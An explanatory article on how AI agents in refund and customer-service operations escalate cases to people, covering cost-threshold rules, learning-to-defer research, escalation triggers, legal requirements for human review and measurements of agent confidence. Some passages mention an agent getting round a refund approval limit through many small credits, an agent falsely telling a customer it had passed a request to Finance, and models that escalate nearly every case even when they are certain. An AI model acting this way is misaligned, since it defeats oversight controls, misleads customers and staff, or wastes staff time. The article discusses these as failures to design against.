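# How Operations Run by AI Agents Route Exceptions to People, and What That Means for Staffing

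## What is an exception, and how does it reach a person?

Companies now use AI agents for routine office work such as answering customers, paying refunds and settling claims. An agent is an AI system, usually built on a language model, that carries out a task in several steps and can act in other systems, for example to look up an order, issue a refund and write to the customer. An exception is a case that the agent can't finish, or one that it could finish but the company wants a person to decide. Exceptions go to staff, meaning the people who handle, approve, check or supervise cases. The number of exceptions and the time each one takes therefore largely determine how many staff a company needs.

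An exception is a case that an agent cannot complete, or is not allowed to complete, without a person. *Exceptions and Exception Handling in Computerized Information Processes* (Strong and Miller, 1995) defined exceptions more narrowly, as cases that computer systems cannot process correctly without manual intervention. It excluded ordinary chores such as record keeping and printing reports, which people do whether or not anything unusual has happened. The definition here is wider because a company can forbid an agent to finish a case that it would have finished correctly. The paper's evidence came from order fulfilment at one large company, where staff routinely corrected the computer's choice of plant before the system forwarded an order. One process at one firm cannot show how common exceptions are in general, but the staff's settled routine is evidence against treating them as rare accidents.

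The idea that managers should focus on the unusual is older still. In *Shop Management*, first published in 1903, the American engineer Frederick Taylor (1911) described the manager of a large business swamped by letters and reports, each of which he thinks he should initial. Under what Taylor called the "exception principle", the manager instead gets short comparative reports, which an assistant has already checked for departures from past averages or standards. The reports were to cover every element of the business, and the assistant was to mark unusually good results as well as bad ones, although the principle is usually summarised as showing managers only the departures. Taylor's exceptions were figures in a summary, picked out by someone other than the worker, whereas a refund agent may have to do the work and also recognise when it should not be handling a case.

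### One refund request, from arrival to closure

Suppose a customer writes to an online shop asking for a refund because her $80 coffee grinder arrived with a cracked lid.

Before anyone works on the request, software decides where it goes. This step, called routing, is the earliest point at which a person can become involved, because a company can send some kinds of request straight to staff. On the platforms described in *Generative AI-Enabled Refund Fraud in Chinese E-Commerce* (2026), claims for a refund without a return of the goods go to a person, and accounts with unusually frequent refunds get a manual review. The paper calls the rule on refund-only claims mandatory, but the platform worker it quotes expressed only the view that such claims should generally not go through automatically, so practice may be less strict. If the customer with the grinder wants a refund without returning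 it, her request may well go straight to a person. That would not be an escalation, which is the transfer of a case or a decision from an agent to a person, because no agent would have had her case yet.

Suppose an agent does get the case. *trajectory-judge* (2026), a study of how well language models grade the work of agents, includes a set of rules for a retail refund agent. The agent must verify who the customer is, look up the order, read the refund policy for the item and confirm that the customer is eligible. It then refunds exactly the authorised amount and replies to the customer, asserting only what it has observed. The agent may grant a refund by itself, but if the customer is not eligible, it must escalate the case to a person instead. The condition that starts an escalation is its trigger, which here is a failed eligibility check. Other common triggers are low confidence, a spending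 limit and a customer's request for a person.

The company can make the agent stop and wait for a person's approval between the eligibility check and the payment. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building AI agents* recommends human oversight of sensitive, irreversible or high-stakes actions, such as large refunds, until the company has more confidence in the agent. The person makes only that decision, and the agent keeps the case. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) uses the term "action commit" for the moment when an agent's instruction takes effect in an outside system. A person can block the refund before that moment, but afterwards the company has to undo it and may not be able to get the money back.

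AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, would let an agent read records without approval, require one reviewer for low-risk changes and set stricter conditions for financial transactions. The reviewer should see the proposed action along with the agent's reasoning, its data sources and the likely consequences. If nobody answers in time, the request should go to someone else, or the system should fall back on a safe default, which typically means blocking the action. A customer waiting for a refund would then not receive it. Approval can also be a formality. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of agents that act outside the chat window, warns of approval prompts that are too frequent, too technical or too late to affect the real decision. For example, if the agent has already promised the customer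 her $80, the approver has little left to decide.

A person can also take over while the work is under way. On the Chinese platforms, the system first makes automatic proposals, and the case goes to a worker only if the customer rejects them. OpenAI suggests limiting failed attempts, so that the agent hands the customer to a person if it still has not understood what she wants after several tries. The staff member who takes over gets the whole case.

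In a lighter form, the agent asks a question and then carries on. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed standard for work that people and agents share, gives an example in its sample log. Alice, a staff member, assigns a support case to an agent. The agent asks her whether to offer a refund or a replacement, she answers, and it drafts a reply. Alice reviews the draft and changes its tone and the credit. The coordinating software then puts the credit to a board, where Bob and Carol vote for it, and another agent issues it. The log is an illustration, not a record of a real case, but it shows how an exception can involve more than a single handover, since three people work on one credit and agents do the steps in between.

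A case can still reach a person after it is closed. Staff may audit a sample of finished cases, and *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of how developers build agents, lists checking after execution as a common pattern, alongside approval beforehand and triggers during the work. The customer may also complain, which is sometimes the only way a case reaches a person. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) includes a test task in which a customer demands a refund far above the small credit the agent may offer, and anything larger needs an approval from Finance that does not exist. One of the wrong replies is to claim that the agent has passed the request to Finance. If an agent did this on a real desk, nobody would be working on the case and staff would learn of it only when the customer wrote again, so an agent that tells a customer it has escalated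 a case must actually have transferred it.

Routing can produce two kinds of error. A missed escalation is a case that should have gone to a person but that the agent completed wrongly. A needless escalation is a case sent to a person that the agent would have completed correctly.

### Why a case becomes an exception

The entry points describe when a person comes in. There are also at least four reasons why one has to.

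**Missing or conflicting information.** The customer may give no order number, or her photograph may show a different grinder. Conflicts are harder to handle because some disappear when the agent checks further. In a test case from *Do Web Agents Investigate Before They Decide?* (2026), a customer says she received a different product from the one she ordered. She has sent back 15 of 30 orders, which looks like fraud, but the notes on her account show that every return was an exchange for another size and that she has brought the shop $5,879.84 in net revenue. The right action is to approve, but an agent that stops at the return rate will either refuse an honest customer or escalate needlessly. The number of exceptions of this kind therefore depends partly on how much the agent checks.

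**A system failure**, such as a payment service that does not respond, usually needs no person, because software can try again. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026) describes the standard method, in which the wait roughly doubles after each failed attempt, from about one second to two, four and eight, up to a fixed maximum. It adds a cap on the number of steps per task, for instance 50, and a check for an agent that keeps repeating the same call. The case becomes an exception when these measures do not resolve the failure. A lack of staff can also cause an exception. *Workflow Exception Patterns*, by Russell, van der Aalst and ter Hofstede, classifies the exceptions in workflow software, which passes work along a set path. Besides technical failures and missed deadlines, it lists unavailable resources, including cases where the system finds no suitable person to take the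 work.

**Some exceptions are situations the rules do not cover.** For example, the customer may have paid for the grinder with points from a loyalty scheme that began last week, and the refund policy does not mention points. Strong and Miller expected them to build up as the business changes and the rules in the computer stay the same. Such cases are awkward because, as Russell and colleagues note in passing, designers can specify a response only to the types of exception they expect. A more general trigger, such as low confidence, has to catch the case. If it does not, the agent will apply a rule that does not fit.

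Some exceptions reach a person because a rule reserves the decision for one, even though the information is complete, the systems work and the rules are clear. The standard example is a refund above a fixed amount. Such a rule can be hard to enforce. Tallam describes a hypothetical support agent that needs approval for refunds over a threshold but could reach the same sum through a series of smaller credits. He proposes attaching the approval requirement to any action that gives the customer money or value, whichever tool the agent uses. People exploit a similar gap when they split an invoice to stay under a signing limit.

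A single request can have several of these causes at once, and each has a different remedy. A better order form reduces missing information, a more reliable payment service reduces failures, and a new line in the policy covers the loyalty points. Neither these fixes nor a more capable agent removes a reserved decision, unless the company also changes what it reserves. Strong and Miller came to a similar view of the order processors they studied. They thought managers should eliminate some exceptions at the source, especially those caused by a poor match between the computer system and the organisation. For exceptions caused by conflicting goals between departments, they thought a well-designed process that combines people and computers would work better than a push for full automation. A refund desk has a similar conflict when customer service wants to keep a buyer happy and Finance wants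 to limit payouts.

### From one case to a whole desk

The refund case is enough to define the few quantities that staffing depends on. Handle time is the minutes of staff work that one case takes. In the sample log, it is the sum of Alice's, Bob's and Carol's minutes. It does not include the hours the customer spends waiting for the board to vote.

The escalation rate is the share of cases started by agents that are then passed to a person. The straight-through processing rate is the share of all incoming cases completed with no human work at any stage. The two rates need not add up to 100%, because they have different denominators and because staff may work on a case that was never escalated. Suppose 100 requests arrive and routing sends 10 straight to staff. Agents start the other 90 and pass on 18, so the escalation rate is 18 out of 90, or 20%. Agents close the remaining 72, and staff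 later audit 2 of them. That leaves 70 requests with no human work, so the straight-through processing rate is 70%.

The escalation rate also depends on the unit counted. Tallam defines it as a share of the agent's actions, while the definition above uses cases. If an agent takes ten actions on every refund and needs approval for one of them, its rate is 10% by actions and 100% by cases. A company can therefore accurately report a 10% rate even though its staff see every refund.

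A seat is one staffed position at one moment. Keeping a seat filled around the clock takes more than four employees on 40-hour weeks, before counting holidays and illness. Occupancy is the share of paid working time that staff spend on cases rather than waiting for them.

A refund desk with no agents shows how these quantities fit together. The desk is invented, and its figures are round numbers that describe no real company. It receives 1,000 cases an hour. Each takes 6 minutes by hand, and staff are 80% occupied. The hourly work comes to 6,000 minutes, or 100 hours, which would keep 100 people busy without a pause. At 80% occupancy the desk needs more:

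1,000 × 6 / 60 / 0.8 = 125 seats

Agents reduce the 1,000. They may also raise the 6, if the cases they leave behind are the slow ones.

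## When should an agent hand a case to a person?

A simple rule is that an agent should hand a case to a person when the expected harm from handling it alone outweighs the staff time the handoff would take.

### The cost rule

Suppose staff time costs the company $60 an hour, so a 6-minute review of a refund request costs $6. A wrong decision costs $60 on average, in money paid out by mistake or in winning back an angry customer. Let p be the chance that the agent's own decision is right. If the agent acts, the expected cost is (1 − p) × $60. If it escalates, the cost is $6, assuming for now that staff are always right. Escalation is cheaper when

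(1 − p) × 60 > 6, that is, when p < 1 − 6/60 = 0.90

In general, an agent should hand a case to a person when its chance of being wrong is greater than the cost of the staff time for a review divided by the cost of an error. If a review costs $6 and an error costs $600, the agent should escalate when it is more than 1% likely to be wrong. If an error costs $12, the threshold is 50%, and if an error costs less than $6, a review is never worth the money.

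The rule is much older than AI agents. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) derived the best rule for when a pattern recognition system should reject an input instead of classifying it. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, put this "reject option" in its usual modern form. If a rejection costs c and an error costs 1, the system should answer only when its confidence is at least 1 − c. In the refund example, c is 0.10. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, restated the rule for language-model agents and proved that no other threshold minimises the expected cost, provided the agent's estimates of its own accuracy are correct. Their model defines the right answer as whatever the person would have chosen, so it does not allow for staff errors.

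Correct estimates are hard to produce. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also proved that a constant bias in the estimates raises the expected cost, and that a larger bias raises it more. An agent that overrates itself by 5 points will keep every case where its true chance of being right is above 85%. A case at 86% then has an expected cost of $8.40, instead of the $6 cost of escalating it. An agent that underrates itself by 5 points will escalate a case at 94%, which costs $6 when acting would have an expected cost of $3.60. Chow's rule has the same problem. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) notes that Chow assumed complete knowledge of the probabilities, and that Fumera and colleagues found the rule performs poorly when the estimates are far off and proposed separate thresholds for different classes of case. A refund desk has another reason to use separate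 thresholds, because its errors differ in cost. If a wrong payment costs $80 and a wrong refusal loses a customer worth $300, the agent needs to be 92.5% sure before paying but 98% sure before refusing.

### When staff make mistakes or have a backlog

Staff also get cases wrong. If they are right 97% of the time, an escalated case costs $6 plus a 3% chance of a $60 error. The agent should then escalate when

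p < 0.97 − 6/60 = 0.87

The threshold falls because a review now buys less. It falls again if the case has to wait. Suppose a busy queue adds $4 of delay cost, for instance because some customers write again while they wait. An escalation now costs $10 before any staff error:

p < 0.97 − 10/60 = 0.80

It can therefore be cheaper to send a refund request to staff on a quiet morning but leave the same request with the agent on a busy afternoon, even though the agent is the same and an error still costs $60. A company that keeps its threshold at 90% all day will send staff many cases that would be cheaper to leave with the agent.

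### Learning to defer

The 97% is an average, and staff do better on some cases than on others. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, proposed "learning to defer", in which a system learns when to pass on a case by taking into account both its own accuracy and that of the person who would receive it. Their example is a model that detects skin cancer but does badly on melanomas without pigment. The reject option would send these cases to the doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at them, the model should decide despite its low confidence. Madras and colleagues showed that the reject option is a special case of learning to defer, where the person's expected loss is the same for every case. Learning to defer replaces the fixed 0.97 in the formula above with a separate estimate for each case.

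Mozannar and Sontag showed that, when all errors are equally serious and asking carries no penalty, the best policy is to defer whenever the person is at least as likely as the model to be right. Adding a penalty for asking gives the threshold above. They also train the model and the deferral rule together, so that the model can specialise. If staff are reliable on damaged goods, for example, training can focus on late deliveries instead. This should help most when the model is too simple, or has too little data, to learn every kind of case well, so the gain is less certain for an agent built on a large general model.

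Specialisation is also risky for staffing. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, point out that a model trained this way performs worst on the cases it expects to pass on. If half the team is ill, the model has to decide those cases itself. They therefore train the two parts separately, which seems the better choice for any desk whose staffing varies. Their method also needs only one staff member's decision per training case, which is closer to the records a real desk keeps. Earlier methods for teams needed a decision from every staff member on every case.

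### Deferring to a limited number of staff

If 150 cases in an hour fall below the threshold and staff can take only 100, the operation should send the cases where a review saves the most money, which are not always those where the agent is least sure. Suppose staff are right 97% of the time. If an error would cost $60 and the agent has an 80% chance of being right, a review saves an average of 0.17 × $60, or $10.20, before subtracting the cost of staff time. If an error would cost $300 and the agent has a 92% chance of being right, a review saves 0.05 × $300, or $15. The second case should go first even though the agent is more confident about it.

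Alves and colleagues make this choice for a whole batch of cases at once. One model estimates whether the automatic decision is right, another estimates how likely each staff member is to be right, and an optimiser assigns the cases within each person's limit. The limits are set when the system runs, not when it is trained. The usual alternative, a fixed penalty for every deferral, cannot adapt when staff work different schedules or take days off. In tests on fraud alerts, the method reduced the cost of wrong decisions by an average of 8.4% compared with the alternatives. But the nine fraud analysts in those tests were simulated, so the result is little evidence of how well anyone can predict real staff's mistakes. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) describes a method that instead learns who is good at what during the work, within long-run limits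 such as staffing.

*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) works out the best policy for cases that arrive one at a time, as they do on a refund desk. The cost of deferring a case includes the review and the extra waiting it causes for later cases, so the confidence threshold below which an agent should defer falls as the backlog grows. In the paper's experiments, a review cost a quarter as much as an error, which would give a threshold of 75% under the simple rule. With the waiting costs and review rate used in those experiments, the paper's formula puts the threshold at no more than about 69%, even when the queue is empty.

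The simple rule does not account for the fact that a company learns whether the agent was right only on the cases that staff review. If the agent becomes too confident about a type of case early on, it stops escalating that type, and no further reviews correct the mistake. Saketos and colleagues therefore have the system assume the lowest value for the agent's accuracy consistent with the reviews so far, so it escalates more at first and less as evidence accumulates. Their analysis assumes that reviewers are always right. Real reviewers make mistakes, so a company would need lower thresholds than theirs, and its system would learn from some wrong labels.

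### Handing over partway through a task

So far, the agent has decided only once whether to hand over a case, after preparing its answer. An agent that works through many steps can notice trouble earlier, so it must choose at each step whether to continue or hand over. Mathematicians call this a stopping problem. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) analyses it for a small model that can hand its work to a stronger one. The trade-off has the same structure when the helper is a person.

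The agent keeps a running estimate of the chance that its finished answer will be right. It starts with its usual success rate and updates the estimate after each step, using a signal such as how evenly it spreads its probabilities over possible next words. Suppose the starting chance is 60%, or odds of 3 to 2. If a signal is three times as common in failed runs as in successful ones, the odds fall to 1 to 2, and the chance to 33%. Uncertainty about the next word is not the same as the chance of failure, so developers have to use past runs with known outcomes to estimate how one relates to the other.

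Shaikh first compares handing over now with finishing the task alone. The threshold is the helper's reliability, minus the handover cost divided by the error cost, plus the cost of the remaining steps divided by the error cost. With the refund figures and an invented cost of 6 cents per step, an agent with 50 steps left should hand over below 0.97 − 0.10 + 0.05, or 92%. At the last step the threshold is 87%, the same as before. The threshold falls as the agent works because a handover saves it fewer remaining steps.

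This comparison leaves out a third choice, which is to take one more step and then decide. The new information from that step can make waiting worthwhile even when the agent's chances look poor. Shaikh finds the best policy by working backwards from the final step, weighing the cost of the remaining steps against the value of new information. In a simulation of 40-step tasks with low-cost steps, waiting was mostly the better choice. The threshold, the chance of success below which the agent should hand over, rose only from 2% to 8% before jumping to 75% at the end. The best policy handed over 40% of tasks and got 96.0% right. The simpler comparison handed over 68%, most of them at the very first step, and got 93.4% right at a higher computing cost. When each step cost ten times as much, the threshold stayed near 100% for the first 20 steps, fell to about 20% and then rose again.

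Shaikh proves that at every step there is some threshold at or below which handing over is best. The proof does not show that the thresholds rise or fall steadily, and Shaikh withdrew an earlier claim that they rise. It also assumes that the signals are independent of one another once the outcome is fixed, which Shaikh accepts is false for real text. Shaikh also shows that, at the threshold from the simpler comparison, poor estimates add at most the cost of an error times the average size of the estimation error. If an error costs $60 and estimates are off by 5 percentage points on average, the limit is $3 a case. Shaikh concludes that improving the estimates helps more than refining the rule.

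The one test on real models used 257 programming tasks and a constant threshold, so it did not test the changing thresholds. Handing tasks over partway reached about 75% accuracy with 30% less computing than finishing every task first and then choosing which to pass on. The stronger model solved 80.9% of all tasks but only 54 of the 97 tasks that the smaller one had failed. Staff may also be right less often on escalated cases than on ordinary ones, so the 97% staff accuracy in the refund example may be too high. If staff were right on 90% of escalated cases, the busy-queue threshold would fall from 80% to 73%.

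Handing a case to a person creates extra work that the model leaves out. For example, if the agent has already cancelled an order, the staff member has to find that out and may have to reverse the cancellation. An agent should therefore resolve its doubts before it changes anything.

### Triggers in practice and how they fail

The agent's chance of being right and the harm an error would do are hard to know for a single case, so companies use proxies for them to trigger a handoff to a person.

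The most direct trigger is low confidence. A common way to measure confidence is to have the model answer the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. Saketos and colleagues found that this worked reasonably well on school mathematics but barely indicated whether answers to medical exam questions were right. On those questions, the larger of two small models was right only 79% of the time even when all its answers agreed. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, distinguish two reasons to reject a case: ambiguity, where the available information does not settle the answer, and novelty, where the input is unlike anything in the training data. A measure based on the model's own output can catch ambiguity but may miss novelty, because the model can be confidently wrong about something it has never seen. A separate filter that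 compares each case with past ones can catch a novel case, such as the refund involving points from a new loyalty scheme, before the agent starts. Confident errors can also lower the escalation rate, which a manager watching only that rate would mistake for improvement. When Shaikh disguised 30% of the failing tasks in the simulation as successes, the share handed over fell from 47% to 37%, but accuracy also fell, from 95.2% to 85.7%.

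A spending limit applies the cost rule with the agent's accuracy held fixed. If the agent is right 95% of the time and a wrong refund costs its full amount, a $6 review by staff who are never wrong pays off above $120, since 5% of $120 is $6. If staff are right 97% of the time, a review prevents only 2 errors in 100, and the limit should be $300. A spending limit fails when the amount is a poor guide to the harm, as when a $15 refund request mentions an injury. An agent can also get around a limit through a series of permitted actions, such as splitting a refund into small credits. In another example from Tallam, an agent reads confidential material and later sends a message outside the company. Each action may be allowed on its own, so the system has to check the second against a record of the first.

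Requiring approval for irreversible actions makes sense because an error that nobody can undo usually costs more. The hard part is deciding which actions are irreversible. A payment is, and a message that promises one may be too. A company can also make an action reversible. If it holds refunds for a day, so that undoing a mistake costs $12 instead of $60, the simple threshold falls from 90% to 50% and far fewer cases need a person.

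Handing a case to a person after repeated failures requires only a simple count, not an estimate of confidence. But the customer has to sit through the failed attempts first, and the rule misses cases where the agent completes the wrong action on its first try. If the count restarts whenever the subject changes, a customer with two connected problems may never reach the limit.

A customer's request for a person can reveal something the agent can't see, such as a previous bad experience. But some customers ask before describing the problem, and many of those escalations will be needless. If the company hides the option to prevent them, it will miss necessary escalations because some customers will give up. Software that detects frustration should help customers who never ask, but it has to infer frustration from words or tone, so it will miss polite customers who are about to leave and flag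 blunt ones who are content. It also gives customers a reason to act angry if they learn that anger gets them a person. Frustration is at best weak evidence that the agent is wrong, since a correct refusal can make a customer as angry as a mistaken one.

Random selection sends staff a fixed share of cases, whatever the agent's confidence. It is the only trigger that reliably shows how accurate the agent is on the cases it would have kept. It stops few individual errors, since a 1% sample lets 99% of them through. On the desk with 1,000 cases an hour, a 1% sample means 10 reviews an hour, or $60 of staff time. If 2% of the agent's decisions are wrong, staff will find about one error every five hours, which is enough to notice a serious decline in accuracy within days.

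### Combining fixed rules with the model's judgement

Fixed rules are predictable and easy to audit, while a model can interpret a case that nobody foresaw. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-in-the-Loop*, describe a customer-service agent in live use that combines the two. The model can propose an answer, a clarifying question or a handover. Program code then uses a record of the conversation to decide whether a handover is appropriate. One message containing the word "human" is not enough to trigger one. Counters limit how often the agent may ask for clarification. The system also gives the model the results of business rules as evidence, but those results do not determine the reply. Wu and colleagues argue that systems that act directly on rules trigger too often when the customer's data is unreliable.

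In a review after launch, 89.5% of the new system's sampled sessions passed, compared with 79.0% of the older system's. The new system also searched for answers differently, so this comparison doesn't show that the handover rules caused the improvement. Wu and colleagues did not fully measure how precise the rule triggers were.

The workload depends heavily on how a company combines the model's flags with its rules. Suppose the model flags 12% of cases, the rules flag 8%, and 5% appear in both groups. Staff get 15% of cases if either flag is enough for an escalation, but only 5% if both are required. On the 1,000-case desk, that is the difference between 15 hours of work and 5. Accepting either flag produces more needless escalations, while requiring both produces more missed ones. A reasonable compromise is to let a few rules for serious harms force an escalation on their own and to weigh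 the other signals together.

The system also has options besides handing the case to a person or letting the agent continue. Tallam lists six ways to interrupt an agent: pause it, escalate, narrow its permissions, modify its action, defer the action until a condition is met, or roll the action back. If the agent proposes a $90 refund on an $80 grinder, software can correct the amount without involving a person.

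### When the law requires a person

Some laws require human involvement no matter how accurate the agent is. Since 2018, Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, has given people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. A company that relies on a contract or consent must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. The regulation gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a significant decision. A refused insurance claim could also qualify, but a dispute over an $80 grinder rarely would.

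A decision still falls under Article 22 if a person merely confirms the agent's output. European data protection authorities say in their guidance that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the result. In the 2023 SCHUFA case, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 so that companies could use the contract exception even where a person could have made the decision. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 permits more automated decisions than Article 22 does but keeps the right to human intervention.

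Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can understand their limits, override their output and stop them. High-risk systems include those that assess creditworthiness, set prices for life and health insurance or screen job applicants, but not an ordinary refund agent. Article 14 does not require a person to decide every case, though two people must verify a match from certain biometric identification systems before anyone acts on it. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for most high-risk uses. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone that date to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. On that timetable, Article 14 does not yet bind a lender's credit agent in December 2026.

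Consumer law comes closest to a general right to reach a person. EU Directive 2023/2673, which covers financial services sold at a distance, has applied since 19 June 2026. If a company uses online tools such as chatbots to explain a product, customers can ask for a person before they sign the contract and, in justified cases, afterwards. Spain's customer service law of December 2025 goes further, letting customers of large companies and essential services ask for a person instead of an automated system. Companies have until the end of December 2026 to adapt. In the United States, a Senate bill introduced in 2025 proposed giving call centre customers a right to be transferred to a person.

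A better agent can reduce requests for a person only if it makes fewer customers want one. If 3% of customers at the desk with 1,000 cases an hour ask for a person, each hour brings staff 30 cases that take three hours of work in total, even if the agent would have handled them all correctly.

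## Do current agents know when to escalate?

Most agents do not reliably escalate at the right times. They tend to overrate their chances of success, and models vary widely in how readily they escalate. The newest models are much better at asking for missing information than those of early 2026, but the best one still fails about a fifth of the tasks in a leading benchmark of that skill.

### An experiment on acting and escalating

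To follow the cost rule, an agent needs a sound estimate of its chance of being right and a threshold that fits the costs. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured both in eight language models, two from each of four families. Each model had to predict human decisions recorded in four datasets: whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would label a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a person would rate higher. A fifth dataset, about whom a self-driving car should save in a crash, served as a check.

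Each test had two turns. In the first, the model read the case and a hint from a simple statistical model, then made a prediction. One hint, for instance, was that lenders had approved 91% of applicants with credit scores above 700. In the second turn, the model saw its own prediction and chose to act on it or escalate. Because the hint showed how accurate a prediction was likely to be, the researchers could compare the model's choices at different levels of accuracy.

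Every model escalated less as accuracy rose, but some escalated much more than others at the same accuracy. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju summarise each model by its implicit threshold, the accuracy at which it escalates half the time. Larger models did not have consistently higher or lower thresholds. The threshold was about 53% for GPT-5-mini but 91% for the smaller GPT-5-nano, and 56% for Qwen3.5-9B but 81% for the much larger Qwen3.5-397B. For Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B it was over 100%, so on the fitted trend they would escalate most cases even when certain to be right.

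None of these thresholds is wrong in itself, because the models had no information about costs in this part of the experiment. But a company that deploys a model without adjusting it also adopts the model's threshold. On the refund desk, where a review costs $6 and an error $60, the threshold should be 90%. A model with a threshold of 56% will usually act on a case it has a 70% chance of getting right, at an expected cost of $18. A model with a threshold above 100% will usually escalate a case it has a 98% chance of getting right, although acting would cost only $1.20 on average. Switching models could therefore sharply change the staff's workload, even if the cases and the accuracy stay the same.

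DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then removed the hint and inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from how often it escalated. They took this estimate to be the accuracy that, when stated in the hint, had produced the same escalation rate. Models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and case type (66%). GPT-5-mini's average estimate of 80% was close to its actual accuracy of 78%, but its estimate was 38 points too low for one type of loan application and 27 points too high for one type of Wikipedia comment. The method assumes that removing the hint changes only a model's estimate of its accuracy, not its general caution.

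A model can also be overconfident and still escalate often. Mixtral 8x7B had the highest average estimate of its own accuracy, 97%, but escalated most cases. A high escalation rate therefore doesn't prove that a model can distinguish its good answers from its bad ones. Escalation also depends on the type of question. On the crash dilemmas, the six models tested escalated 68% to 98% of cases, and the hint made little difference.

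### Stating the costs, reasoning and fine-tuning

The researchers next told two of the models that a wrong action is four times as bad as an escalation, so the best threshold for acting is 75% confidence. They also let them reason longer before answering. The table shows how often each model made the better choice.

| Condition | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 62.0% | 64.7% |
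| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Neither more reasoning nor being given the costs helped Qwen3.5-9B much alone. With more reasoning, the model predicted better but escalated less, so it acted on too many doubtful cases. With both changes, it could use the costs in its reasoning. The size of the gains is uncertain because the runs with more reasoning used only 50 cases per condition instead of 250. Even in the best result, about one choice in eight was wrong.

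Fine-tuning (further training on examples) worked better. The examples taught Qwen3.5-9B to read the accuracy from the hint and apply the cost rule. It then chose correctly in nearly 100% of cases, including on the film ratings, which it had not seen in training. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the hint contained the hard part of the answer and the model only had to do the arithmetic.

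Without the hint, the share of correct choices fell to about 84%. The model still did the arithmetic correctly, but it made up the accuracy figure, usually between 75% and 85%. A made-up figure does little harm at extreme cost ratios. If an error costs 50 times as much as an escalation, the threshold is 98%, and the model escalates whether it guesses 75% or 85%. But at a ratio of four, where the threshold is 75%, the model chose correctly only 48% to 68% of the time.

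This gap matters because a working agent rarely gets a reliable accuracy figure with each case. On the refund desk the threshold is 90%, so a model that always guesses its accuracy is 75% to 85% would send every request to staff. The company would then pay for both the agent and a full staff. To use such a model well, the company would have to give it an accuracy figure, for example from staff reviews of past refunds of the same type.

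The experiment also tested only single yes-or-no choices with known costs, and most of the models were small or now have newer successors. The exact percentages are therefore weak evidence about the best models of December 2026. The large differences within model families are still a good reason to measure a model's threshold before using it, and again whenever the model changes.

### Confidence on long tasks

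On a task with many steps, the important estimate is the chance that the whole task will succeed. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) warns that a single score for the accuracy of an agent's estimates across all steps and tasks can mislead. If hard tasks fail more often, an agent can appear to foresee its failures just by giving lower estimates on hard tasks, without detecting whether its current attempt is going well.

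Agents' stated confidence is often far too high. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked agents to estimate their chance of success before, during and after a task. Some agents that succeeded 22% of the time predicted a 77% success rate. *Last Step Matters* (2026) reports a similar gap on long tasks. Average confidence was 77% halfway through, but 31% of the tasks succeeded. By the end, confidence had fallen to 65%, more than twice the success rate. A rule that escalated tasks when confidence was below 75% would have let a task with average confidence continue at the halfway point.

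If an agent always overrates itself by the same amount, a company can correct for it by comparing past confidence with past results, but this does not help if the agent gives similar figures to tasks that will succeed and tasks that will fail. *Last Step Matters* found that early confidence was a weak guide to which tasks would fail. In Shaikh's test on programming tasks, the signals also became better at separating good answers from bad ones as the answer progressed. This favours checking a refund agent just before it makes the payment, when it has gathered the evidence but can still stop.

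Kaddour and colleagues found that agents' estimates before starting work tended to separate successes from failures better than an ordinary review afterwards, although the difference was not always significant. Operations therefore can't safely assume that an agent judges its finished work well. Confidence matched results best when the agent was asked to look for bugs. A refund desk could have its agent look for reasons why a refund might be wrong before asking how sure it is.

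Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, trained a simple model to estimate the chance of success from the record of all the agent's steps, rather than from the agent's own statement. It beat the other methods they tried on eight benchmarks. Such a model could supply the accuracy figure that the fine-tuned Qwen model lacked, once staff had reviewed enough past cases to train it.

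### Asking for missing information

Sometimes an agent needs only one fact from a person to finish a case. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents notice such gaps. They removed, made vague or contradicted three to five pieces of information in each of 300 software and database tasks. One database task asks for the number of "quick pit stops" in motor races without defining "quick". The agent can question a simulated person, played by another language model, which gives the missing information only if the question is about one of the gaps.

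The benchmark measures recall, the share of gaps the agent asks about, and precision, the share of its questions that concern a real gap. Low recall resembles missed escalations, and low precision resembles needless ones. The combined score, Ask-F1, is the harmonic mean of the two, so it stays low if either is low. An agent that finds four of five gaps by asking 50 questions has 80% recall but only 8% precision, which gives an Ask-F1 of 14.5%.

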